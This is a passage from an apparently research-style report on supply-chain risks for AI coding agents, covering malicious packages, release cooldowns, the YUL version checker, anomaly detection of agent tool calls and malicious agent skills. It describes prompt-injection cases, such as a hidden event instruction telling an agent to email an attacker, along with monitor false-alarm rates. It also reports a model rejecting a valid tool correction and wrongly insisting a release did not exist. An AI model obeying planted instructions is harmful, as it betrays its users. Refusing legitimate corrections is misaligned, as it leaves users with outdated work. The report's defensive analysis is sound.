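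Nobody seems to know what that share is, and hijacked releases could make it very small. In July 2025, attackers compromised eslint-config-prettier, a tool for JavaScript programmers. CrowdStrike says the package is downloaded over 30 million times a week, or about 180,000 times an hour. If a quarter of those downloads had fetched the malicious version, one hour would have produced more malicious downloads than MALFEX did in three years.

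### How many new packages are malicious?

New packages are malicious much less often than new domains. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or 0.1% of the total. *MalGuard* (2025) examined all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI in about five weeks around January 2025 and confirmed 113 as malicious, or 0.18%. Both figures are minimums, since the detectors must have missed some malware.

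Most of those uploads were probably updates to existing packages. Jiang and colleagues counted 619,000 packages on PyPI in January 2025, and Churilov counted 857,000 in July 2026, an increase of about 440 a day. The two detectors found between two and three malicious packages a day. If all of those had new names, about 0.6% of new names on PyPI were malicious. This estimate is rough, partly because the increase leaves out packages that PyPI removed.

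A new name on PyPI is therefore far less alarming than a new domain, since 10% of new domains end up on blocklists. If an agent encountered new packages in the proportions found on PyPI, refusing all of them would mean refusing well over a hundred harmless packages for each malicious one it avoided.

### Classifiers that use metadata

Registries publish other metadata besides age and download counts. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that malicious packages tend to have shorter descriptions, fewer authors, fewer dependencies and missing web links. A classifier can combine these clues, but an attacker who knows about them can quickly write a longer description. The paper therefore advises against relying heavily on metadata.

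Halder and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2024, in work that *AgentGuard* (2026) summarises. They sorted metadata by how difficult it is for an attacker to change, using two properties:

- **Monotonicity** means that a value can move in only one direction. A package's age can increase but never decrease.
- **Restricted control** means that the package's owner can't set the value directly. Other people decide whether to give a project a star, for example.

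Halder and colleagues counted a feature as difficult to manipulate if it had either property. Descriptions have neither, so they are easy to manipulate.

The number of versions a package has is a weak signal of safety because, although it can only go up, an attacker can publish fifty versions in an afternoon. Age is a better signal, because an attacker can only get an older package by waiting or by taking over an old one. The version number doesn't help, because the publisher chooses it. OpenSourceMalware describes a malicious package, checkout-mobile-bnpl, with the version number 35.6.9, which might suggest a long history to someone who doesn't check the dates.

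Age can also mislead a classifier trained on past packages. Registries remove malicious packages when they find them, while harmless ones keep getting older. The classifier may learn that old packages are safe partly because the registry has already removed the malicious ones. Age would then look more useful in tests than it is for detecting malicious packages that nobody has found yet.

Old age can even be a warning sign. *What are Weak Links in the Node.js Package Manager (NPM) Supply Chain?* examined the metadata of 1.63 million npm packages and proposed six signs of weakness. One is an inactive package with inactive maintainers. Another is a maintainer whose email address uses an expired domain, because an attacker could buy the domain and use the address to take over the account. The study found 2,818 such addresses. The longest-lived malicious package that Ohm and colleagues studied,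 rpc-websocket, was an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over.

### What age and popularity add to reading the code

Detectors that examine code can be far more precise than an age check. *MalGuard* flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, and 113 of those were malicious, a precision of 78%. Most of the 31 false alarms were test packages that used suspicious functions for harmless purposes. Its false-positive rate was 0.05%, so even if it caught only half of the malware, a flag would multiply the odds that a package was malicious by about 1,000. *One Detector Fits All* averaged 2.48 correct detections and about two false alarms a day, a precision of 55%.

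Some code detectors leave popularity out. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) describes one that works on both npm and PyPI and was designed not to need information that some registries don't provide. *AgentGuard*, by contrast, combines metadata with code to distinguish harmless lookalikes from malicious ones, and criticises ConfuGuard for ignoring what packages contain. Such combined systems also use many other kinds of metadata, so it is hard to tell how much of their benefit comes from age and downloads.

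Age and download counts have a clearer advantage in speed. An agent can look them up in about a second, whereas the detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* takes an average of 34 seconds per package. An agent could use the quick check to decide which packages need the slow one. Both checks have to happen before the install command, because 94.4% of the malicious packages in that study ran their code during installation.

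Because an agent or a company has fewer packages to check than a registry, it can also tolerate the false alarms from a more sensitive detector. *One Detector Fits All* tested this at a large company that used 1,596 packages. With the detector set to a 10% false-positive rate, the security team had to review only 1.24 false alarms a day.

### Which attacks trigger which signals?

The table shows which signals each kind of attack would trigger if the malicious version had just come out or, in the last two rows, if it had been available for a year or more.

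| Attack | New name? | New version? | Few downloads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh lookalike or invented name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependency confusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lookalike that adds malware later | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Hijacked release of a popular package | No | Yes | No |
| Takeover of an abandoned package | No | Yes | Often |
| Long-lived obscure malware | No | No | Yes |
| Long-lived malware with many downloads | No | No | No |

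In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's private package, hoping that the company's tools will fetch the public one by mistake. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes such a campaign. The company may have used the name for years, so an agent would have to check how long the name has existed in the public registry.

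The third row comes from Jiang and colleagues' analysis of 240 npm packages with deceptive names. In 32 of them (13.3%), the attacker added the malware at least five days after the first release. A rule that blocked names less than five days old would have allowed these packages by then, even though the malicious version was new.

Hijacked releases trigger only the version-age signal. Attackers hijacked axios, eslint-config-prettier and, recently, jscrambler, a tool that makes JavaScript code harder to copy. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) reports that the malicious version appeared on 11 July 2026 and stole passwords for cloud services, among other things.

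Checking whether a version is new would cover five of the seven rows, but every legitimate update is also new. Adding a check for few downloads would cover MALFEX, but would also flag more than nine in ten npm packages. Requiring all three signals would flag far fewer harmless packages, though it would reliably catch only the first two rows.

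## Does waiting before installing a new release prevent attacks?

Waiting a few days before installing a new release would have stopped most known attacks in which somebody published malware under an established package's name. In the largest set of such attacks with known exposure times, a three-day wait would have kept out 40 of 41 malicious releases. But those attacks happened when few people waited, and waiting also delays security fixes unless the waiting rule exempts them.

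### How a cooldown works

A project usually accepts a range of versions of each package, such as "1.26 or newer", and the package manager normally picks the newest version in that range. With a cooldown, it picks the newest version that has also been in the registry for a minimum time. Willison (2026) gives an example with pip, the standard Python installer. Three days after releasing version 0.31 of a tool called LLM, Willison told pip to install a version at least four days old, and it installed 0.30.

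Most of the packages in an application are indirect dependencies, which nobody on the project chose. Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive whom ReversingLabs interviewed, puts their share at 64%. At least two package managers, pnpm for JavaScript and Bundler for Ruby, apply the age limit to indirect dependencies, contrary to Agarwal's claim that cooldowns don't cover them.

Many projects have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package from the last install. Package managers normally reinstall those versions, so a cooldown matters mainly when somebody adds or updates a package. An agent that starts a new project has no lockfile, so a cooldown can affect every package it installs.

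A cooldown can leave gaps even where somebody has turned it on:

- **New packages.** pnpm's default cooldown is "loose", which means that it installs a younger release if no version in the range is old enough. An invented package name that an attacker registered an hour ago would therefore get through. If users set the cooldown themselves, recent versions of pnpm treat it as strict and refuse the package.
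- **Other commands.** A setting in one project's files doesn't apply elsewhere. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* points out that a single `pip install litellm` outside the project would have been enough to infect a machine during the attack on that package in March 2026. Agents often run one-off commands like this.
- **Other tools.** Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, delays only the updates that it proposes. It can't stop a person or an agent from installing a ten-minute-old release by hand.

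Users can also exempt packages on purpose, for instance those that their own company publishes.

### How many projects wait?

Package managers adopted cooldowns quickly. pnpm and Yarn added them in September 2025, Bun in October, and Deno and the Python tool uv in December. npm followed in February 2026. At first pip accepted only a fixed cut-off date, but in April it added a limit set in days. pnpm has since made a one-day cooldown its default.

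GitHub gave Dependabot an optional cooldown in July 2025 and made a three-day wait the default a year later. Security updates are exempt. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that three days covers the period in which most of these attacks are active without delaying updates longer than necessary.

The best data on uptake come from before that default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 1,462 active projects with a working Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of these (9%) adopted a cooldown, and none had abandoned it completely by the end of that period. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64% chose seven days, and the rest chose delays ranging from two to 42 days.

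The popularity of seven days doesn't show that it is the best delay. Of the 75 projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automated configuration checker. Zizmor, the checker that the researchers mention most, warns by default about any cooldown shorter than seven days, so many projects may have chosen seven days just to clear the warning. The study also measures only how many projects wait, not whether waiting protected them.

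Fast updating was common outside these projects. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations Datadog studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

### How long do malicious releases stay available?

In November 2025, Woodruff argued for cooldowns based on ten attacks. In eight of them, the malicious code was available for less than a week. A 14-day wait would have stopped nine of the ten. The exception was the backdoor in xz, a compression tool for Linux, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

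*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers a larger set of 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used a maintainer's stolen password or publishing token. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The median release was available for 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of the 41 releases, and a cooldown of either three or seven days would have blocked 40. The remaining release is counted as getting past the longer cooldowns because its removal time is unknown.

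The table combines these results with reports on individual attacks.

| Attack | Time available | 12-hour wait | 3-day wait | 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework (November 2026) | Under an hour | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| chalk and debug (September 2025) | About 2 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| axios (March 2026) | About 3 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
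| Nx (2025) | About 4 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Shai-Hulud (2025), two sampled packages | Under a day | Unclear | Stops it | Stops it |
| litellm and telnyx (2026) | Under a day | Unclear | Stops it | Stops it |
| eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, five releases | Over a day for four, unknown for one | Misses four, one unclear | Stops four, one unclear | Stops four, one unclear |
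| xz (2024) | About five weeks | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects. The two Shai-Hulud worms were malware that spread by itself, using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of more packages. According to Datadog Security Labs, the Nx attack and the two worms together compromised over 1,300 npm packages. Santos-Grueiro's set includes only one or two packages from each worm, so we can't tell from it how long the others stayed available.

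The most recent case is Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python package for building AI agents. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an attacker published version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and both were gone from PyPI by 21:30. (Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives the removal time as about 21:20.) The malware ran whenever the affected Python installation started, even if no program used the package. It collected passwords and access tokens and sent them to a public web service.

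That service captured at most 50 of the malware's messages. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in 55 minutes, although some of those would have been older versions. So the attack probably had real victims even though it lasted under an hour.

The last safe version, 1.26.0, was five days old at the time. An agent with a three-day cooldown would have received it, while one with a seven-day cooldown would have received an older version.

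These figures cover only attacks that people found and reported, so they leave out unnoticed malicious releases, which a cooldown is least effective against. Most of the attacks were hijacked releases of well-known packages, which have many users and attentive maintainers. Ohm and colleagues found that obscure malware often lasts for months, so a week's wait does little against it.

Another check can help with the few hijacked releases that outlast a short cooldown. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. For instance, earlier versions may have come with a signed record of the automated workflow that built them, while the new one has none. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait would have missed, so the two rules together would have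 stopped the whole set. Attackers could adapt, though, because in 15 of the 17 cases they had enough access to add the missing evidence.

### Would attacks last longer if everyone waited?

Woodruff's critics say these exposure times were short because most people updated quickly. If people discover malware because it harms someone, fewer early installs would mean slower discovery. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also objects on moral grounds, describing people without a cooldown as unpaid and unwitting beta testers for everyone else.

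A simple model shows when this would matter. Suppose that people discover an attack only through early installs, and that each one is equally likely to lead to discovery. If an attack lasts T hours when nobody waits, and a share w of users then starts waiting, the expected time until discovery becomes:

T / (1 − w)

The axios attack lasted about three hours. If 90% of users had waited, it would have lasted about 30 hours on this model, and a three-day cooldown would still have worked. If 99% had waited, it would have lasted 300 hours, or 12.5 days, and even a seven-day cooldown would have failed. The three-day cooldown would have stopped working once about 96% of users waited. When an attack takes longer to discover, far fewer users can wait before a cooldown fails. For an attack that originally lasted 2.5 days, a three-day cooldown would fail once 17% of users waited, and a seven-day one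 once 64% did.

For the quickest attacks, then, cooldowns could become far more common before they stopped working. But the model supports the moral objection, because if discovery takes a certain number of victims on average, waiting changes who they are without reducing their number.

Defenders of cooldowns reject the model's main assumption. In the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, one reply says the delay is meant to give maintainers time to warn users that their credentials were stolen. Another describes a hypothetical registry that shows new releases only to security scanners until they pass. If scanners or maintainers find the malware just as quickly when fewer people install it, each additional person who waits is one fewer potential victim.

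### Who finds the malware?

Scanners can find malicious packages before any victim complains. *One Detector Fits All* reported 346 such packages to the community from its tests on PyPI and at a large company. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 on PyPI that were missing from two major databases of known malware and vulnerabilities. Even *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* acknowledges that scanners are getting good, partly because they inspect the finished package and can detect when it differs from the project's published source code.

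Scanners also miss some malicious packages, such as the password stealer in *CHASE* that stayed on PyPI for years. Most of the packages in these studies were malicious from the start, so the studies provide little evidence of how quickly scanners catch a hijacked release of a popular package.

Nobody appears to have recorded who first noticed each of the major hijacks. GitHub credits "the community" with catching the malicious versions of chalk and debug, which could mean a victim, a maintainer or a security company. The discovery of the xz backdoor clearly depended on use, because somebody noticed that a computer running it was unusually slow.

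The agent-framework attack left clues that were visible without running the package. The project's code repository had no release called 1.26.1, and its main branch didn't contain the new code. Microsoft's releases normally had two files and came out with a matching release of a companion package, but this one had a single file and still depended on the companion's old version. Read doesn't say whether any of these clues led to the discovery, but a scanner could have detected them all within minutes.

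Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to adapt by writing malware that stays inactive until the cooldown has passed. Such malware would evade anyone who looks only at what a package does when it runs, but a maintainer could still notice a release that nobody on the team made, and a scanner could still find code that isn't in the repository. Waiting is therefore risky for an attacker with a stolen password, because somebody may remove the release before the malware activates. The risk is much lower if the project trusts the attacker as a maintainer, as in the xz attack.

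### Holding releases at the registry

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before making it public. Debian, a version of Linux, already does this in a similar way, holding packages for two to ten days before moving them into its "testing" collection. During the wait, a registry could let scanners examine the release, publish a list of changes and offer the release to volunteer testers. It could also tell every maintainer that a release was coming, which might immediately reveal that a password had been stolen.

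A registry-wide delay would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. It would also cover one-off commands and every package manager, so an agent could not get around it by using a tool without the right setting. The main drawback is that the registry would need staff to decide which urgent fixes could skip the delay. The essay suggests that companies could pay for a faster review, and that their fees could help fund the security team.

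The proposal works only if the defenders are right about detection. Nobody could install a release during the holding period, so scanners, maintainers and volunteers would have to find malware without accidental victims to reveal it. Any malware they missed would become available to everyone at once when the period ended. But if they can find malware this way, ordinary cooldowns don't depend on victims either, and the free-rider objection is much weaker. The registry's version would still be better then, because it covers everyone.

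The forum post proposes phased rollouts instead, in which a new release reaches a small share of users first and then gradually the rest. This still provides early warnings, but spreads the risk more fairly than having the least careful people always go first.

### Late security fixes

Waiting is dangerous when the new release fixes a vulnerability, since attackers can exploit the old version in the meantime. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) generally recommends a seven-day delay but warns that "delay becomes the dangerous option" once a fix exists.

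Waiting to install a new release can delay the fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. Dikbiyik (2026), in *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report*, cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that attackers exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before their public disclosure. Waiting another week to install the fix would double that exposure. But Dikbiyik's team judged that only 58 of the more than 48,000 vulnerabilities researchers catalogued in 2025 posed a genuine threat to companies' supply chains. An exemption for urgent fixes would therefore rarely apply, provided somebody could identify the urgent ones in time.

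Without an exemption, a cooldown can halt a project. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* argues that cooldowns deadlock with the tools that protect projects from known vulnerabilities. For example, a security check might block a program's build because one of its packages is vulnerable, while the cooldown blocks the only version of that package that fixes the vulnerability.

Dependabot avoids this by sending security updates immediately and overriding pnpm's and Yarn's own cooldowns for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown if the version in a project's lockfile has a published security warning.

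These exemptions depend on somebody having published a warning. Maintainers sometimes release a fix first and disclose the vulnerability later, so that users can update before attackers learn about it. Until the disclosure, the fix looks like any other new release, and the cooldown delays it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that most projects using Maven, the main system for Java packages, did not install the fix during that interval anyway, because they updated on their normal schedule and did not respond to disclosures. Delays were shortest in the few projects that used Dependabot's routine version updates, which Dependabot now holds for three days.

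A three-day cooldown is short compared with how far behind most software is. In a Datadog report, the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. For a project that updates twice a year, a cooldown hardly changes how long it goes without fixes. The cooldown delays fixes most for projects that would otherwise have updated on the first day.

Rules that check for signs of hijacking can block a fix for much longer. In July 2023, a maintainer of semver, a widely used JavaScript package that compares version numbers, manually published a security fix for an older version. The fix, 6.3.1, lacked the signed record of origin that newer releases had, so pnpm's evidence rule treats it as a possible takeover. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages with the rule turned on, and 16 failed, 14 of them because of this fix.

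### Agents that choose old versions

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, address the opposite problem to cooldowns. Coding agents often write a version number from memory, and the model may have learned it months or years ago. The researchers cite a 2015 finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. (This is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may neglect security in other ways.)

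Their tool, YUL, runs inside the agent's harness and works as follows:

1. The agent tries to save a file that lists a project's dependencies, or runs a command that installs a particular version.
2. YUL intercepts the action and looks up the newest release of each package in its registry.
3. If the agent's choice excludes the newest release, or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the action and tells the agent what to change.
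4. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check.

The researchers tested YUL on 60 programming tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any package. One agent was Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, and the other was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in a different harness, OpenCode. Each agent did every task three times with YUL and three times without it. Without YUL, Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%. The results varied greatly between package systems.

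| Outdated choices without YUL | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (ready-made steps for automated builds) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Sharma and colleagues counted any version behind the newest as outdated, whether or not it had a known vulnerability, so these are not rates of insecure choices. Some older versions were also chosen deliberately, because the newest one didn't work with the other software on the machine.

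With YUL, Opus ended up on the newest release in 39 of 42 outdated runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. Two of the five failures happened because DeepSeek rejected the correction. YUL recommended releases that came out after DeepSeek's training data ended, and the model sometimes treated the recommendation as a possible prompt injection. In one run, its reasoning included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist", although v7 had been released. Opus never raised such objections, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat messages from tools like YUL as if they came from the user.

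The zeros for npm and PyPI are the most relevant result for cooldowns. The agents did well there because they mostly used install commands that fetch the newest version, which is also how a person or an agent installs a hijacked release in its first hour. Agents therefore seem to need a cooldown more than they need YUL in these two registries, where most of the attacks in the earlier table took place.

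### Can an agent be both cautious and up to date?

In its current form, YUL conflicts with a cooldown. Suppose an agent had written agent-framework 1.26.0 into a project at 21:10 on 17 November. YUL would have rejected that version, which was safe, and recommended 1.26.2, which was malicious. A strict cooldown in the package manager would have blocked 1.26.2, leaving the agent with no version that satisfied both rules.

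Sharma and colleagues mention cooldowns only as something that makes outdated software last longer. But their main concern is versions that are months or years old, and a three-day wait would leave an agent far more up to date than its memory does. A combined rule could work like this:

1. Find the newest release that is at least three days old.
2. If it has no published vulnerability, require the agent to use it.
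3. If it has one, allow the exact release that the security warning names as the fix, however new it is.

On 17 November, this rule would have selected 1.26.0. It would also have replaced the versions that agents remembered from training. It would allow an announced fix on the day it came out, but delay an unannounced one by up to three days. Nobody appears to have tested such a combination with agents.

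The third step should exempt only one named release because a broader exemption could also let in malicious ones. The axios maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand, and pnpm's evidence rule blocked it. Santos-Grueiro points out that a project that responded by exempting all of axios would also have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4. An attacker could still try to misuse the exemption by reporting a flaw in the current version and naming a malicious release as the fix, so the warning should come from a database that checks reports before publishing them.

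## Do unusual API calls, tools and skills signal harm?

An agent's action is weak evidence of harm if it is merely unusual compared with what the agent or its user did before, but much stronger evidence if the user's request gives no reason for it. The popularity of a skill that people download for their agents hardly helps to tell whether it is malicious, and most of these skills are too new for their age to help much either.

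### Rare everywhere, or only new here?

Besides fetching packages, files and domains, an agent takes actions such as sending email, editing records and moving money. An action can be rare everywhere, or new only for a particular user, organisation or agent.

When an agent at a small firm creates an administrator account in the firm's cloud storage for the first time, the action is new to the firm but routine at other companies. The firm calls an accounting program it wrote for itself every day, but no other company has ever made that call.

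An agent can look up how often a package has been downloaded, but there seems to be no public count of how often an API call is made. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) used download counts to estimate which tools agents use, but one download can lead to thousands of calls or none. In practice, anyone who wants to know whether a call is unusual has to compare it with local logs.

### Counting calls and scoring the rare ones

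Anomaly detection, as Axelsson (2000) defines it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, treats everything unusual for a user or computer as suspect. A simple version for an agent's calls works like this:

1. Sort the calls in the log into kinds, for example by the name of the tool.
2. Count how often each kind occurred over some past period.
3. Estimate each kind's probability as p = (n + 1) / (N + K), where n is the count for that kind, N is the total number of calls and K is the number of kinds. The added 1 stops a kind that has never occurred from getting a probability of zero.
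4. Score each new call as −log₂ p. Each extra point means that the call is half as common.
5. Flag calls that score above a threshold, chosen so that the rule would have flagged a tolerable share of past calls.

In an invented example, an agent with 20 tools made 10,000 calls last month. It read files 6,000 times, sent email nine times and never deleted a database. Reading a file scores 0.7, sending an email 10 and deleting a database 13.3, so a threshold of 9 would flag emails and database deletions.

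The results depend heavily on how calls are sorted into kinds. Many agents have a general tool that runs any command, and if the log is sorted by tool name, a command that lists files and one that uploads passwords count as the same kind. This is common, since tools for open-ended environments such as a web browser or a command line are 14% of the tools in Stein's data but 45% of downloads. If the log is instead sorted by the full command, with every file name and address, nearly every call would be unique, like the program files that exist on only one machine.

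Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested a more elaborate version. It looks at the last 20 calls and measures how often each tool appears, how varied the inputs are and how the calls are spaced in time. It then calculates how far these measurements are from normal:

D = √((φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ))

φ is the list of measurements, and μ is the list of their usual averages. Σ records how much each measurement usually varies and which ones vary together, so a change in a measurement that always fluctuates adds little to D. The term λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable.

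### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector flags every intrusion record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of the intrusion records, at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it flags every intrusion record.

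The false-positive rate therefore matters far more than recall. Two-thirds precision on this network requires a likelihood ratio of 100,000, whereas PREDATOR, the system that scores new domains, achieved 200. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and mills suggesting that operators have usually stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. The argument is weaker when an intruder uses a stolen account for hours, because the attack then produces many more records.

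In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used anomaly detection on their networks when researchers had published so much about it. One reason they gave is that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble none of them. Another is that normal network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common. A third is that mistakes do more harm than in product recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing.

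After a system correctly detects something unusual, someone still has to find out whether the cause is an attack, a broken machine or a new employee. Sommer and Paxson call this problem the semantic gap. They advised researchers to look for particular kinds of attack in narrow settings.

### Tests on agents' tool calls

Shavit compared anomaly detection with a check based on the user's task. Before the agent reads anything, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task should need, along with any inputs the request determines. Ordinary code then compares each call with that list. In one test, a user asked who was invited to a networking event, so the list contained only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description included a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The check blocked the email because the task did not need one, and would have done so however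 often that user normally sent email.

The tests used logs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. Shavit joined the logs into sessions for twelve invented users. Hidden instructions hijacked the agent in some sessions, while in others a different person took over the account and made their own requests. The table shows the share of the attackers' calls that each method caught at a 5% false-positive rate, where random guessing would catch 5%.

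| What the method compared each call with | Hijacked agent | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier calls in the same session | 11% | 12% |
| The user's earlier sessions | 7% | 24% |
| The user's request | 76% | 5% |

As a sign that an agent has been hijacked, a call that is unusual for the user has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, while a call that the user's request doesn't need has a ratio of about 15. If an intruder has taken over the user's account, the calls fit the intruder's own requests, so the user's history is a better signal, though still a weak one.

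On a busy system, even the check based on the request would raise more false alarms than a person could review. Axelsson's network produces 100,000 events a day if every ten records count as one event. With a 5% false-positive rate, the check would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day and catch an average of 1.5 of the two attacks.

Exempting harmless kinds of call reduces false alarms. Shavit's list of permitted tools, used without checking inputs, stopped 79% of the attacks that had succeeded and flagged 10.1% of harmless calls. Exempting calls that only read the user's own data cut the second figure to 3.4% without reducing the share of attacks stopped, which raised the likelihood ratio from about 8 to 23. In a fuller version, a second language model reviewed the flagged calls, taking a median of 3.6 seconds per call. It released about a quarter of the harmless ones and none of the harmful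 ones.

These results come from replaying the logs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and assume that a blocked agent doesn't find another way to do the same harm. Newer models may need the check less, since GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 planted instructions in a small trial.

Anomaly detection works better for agents that repeat a fixed procedure, which fits Sommer and Paxson's advice. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that files purchase requests. Their system learns the usual order and conditions of tool calls from past runs, then flags runs that break the pattern. Its best result on the hospital agent was 96% recall and 97% precision.

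That precision depends on the share of abnormal runs in the test data, which the reported accuracy implies was about half. The accuracy also implies that the system wrongly flagged about 3.3% of normal runs. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 were abnormal, precision would fall below 3%. Liu and colleagues also tried the system at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 planted changes to an agent's sequence of calls. This again measures recall, which does not count false alarms.

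*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the same problem. It detects runs in which an agent fails at its task, with a precision of at least 97% on data in which 87% of runs failed. If 5% of runs failed, a detector with the paper's standard false-positive rate of 10% could have a precision of at most about 34%.

### Does a baseline of human behaviour fit an agent?

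Most organisations' logs of normal activity record what people do, so agents probably look abnormal by comparison. An agent can issue commands seconds apart, try ten variants of a failed command, and use options that most people have never heard of. No published study appears to have tested a detector tuned on human activity on agents' logs, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise.

Some indirect evidence suggests that there would be many false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested whether language models could find attacks in system logs. The models flagged many harmless activities, apparently because they reacted to odd names and high volumes of activity, both of which coding agents routinely produce.

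An organisation could keep a separate baseline for agents, but it would need to know which actions the agents took. An earlier version of the detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) could mistake ordinary scripts for agents if a developer had set up the computer to use the company's AI gateway. The current version flagged none of nine harmless test cases, but with so few cases the true false-positive rate could be as high as 28%.

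A baseline for agents would also go out of date quickly. Stein found that tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. A detector trained on the earlier usage would have flagged much of the later activity as suspicious.

Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because the user's request is usually written down and a detector can compare each action with it. A company's logs rarely show what an employee was trying to do, so a detector can only compare the employee's actions with past behavior.

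### How many skills are malicious?

The number of public skills grew ninefold in three months, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that SkillsMP, a marketplace that lists skills found on GitHub, had 1.64 million of them on 6 June 2026. The researchers downloaded 1.43 million.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 20%. The highest is for ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, where a single campaign planted 1,184 malicious skills in early 2026. According to *SkillGate* (2026), these made up roughly 20% of the listings. The lowest comes from a study, cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026), that collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by observing their behaviour.

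Two other counts fall in between. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports on 900,000 skills that the security company ESET examined.

| Source | What counts as bad | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillGate* | Part of one campaign on ClawHub | About 20% |
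| Pandey and colleagues | Judged malicious or suspicious | 5.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Judged malicious | 3.3% |
| ESET, in Palmer | Suspicious | About 2.8% |
| ESET, in Palmer | Blocked as malicious | About 0.3% |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | Confirmed by observing behaviour | 0.16% |

As with domains, much of the spread in these figures comes from differing definitions. About a third of the skills with any sign of threat in Pandey and colleagues' data were openly presented as offensive security tools, which a professional tester might want. The lowest figure could be an undercount, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an earlier scan had marked as suspicious.

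The ClawHub figure also shows how much one attacker can change the base rate of a small marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that twelve accounts published all 1,184 skills and that one of them published 677. Attackers often upload many skills at a time, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), so a burst of uploads from a new account might be a better warning than the age of any one skill. PREDATOR used similar patterns to find attackers' domains. But honest publishers also upload in bulk, and one published 266 of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined.

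### Do popularity and age separate good skills from bad?

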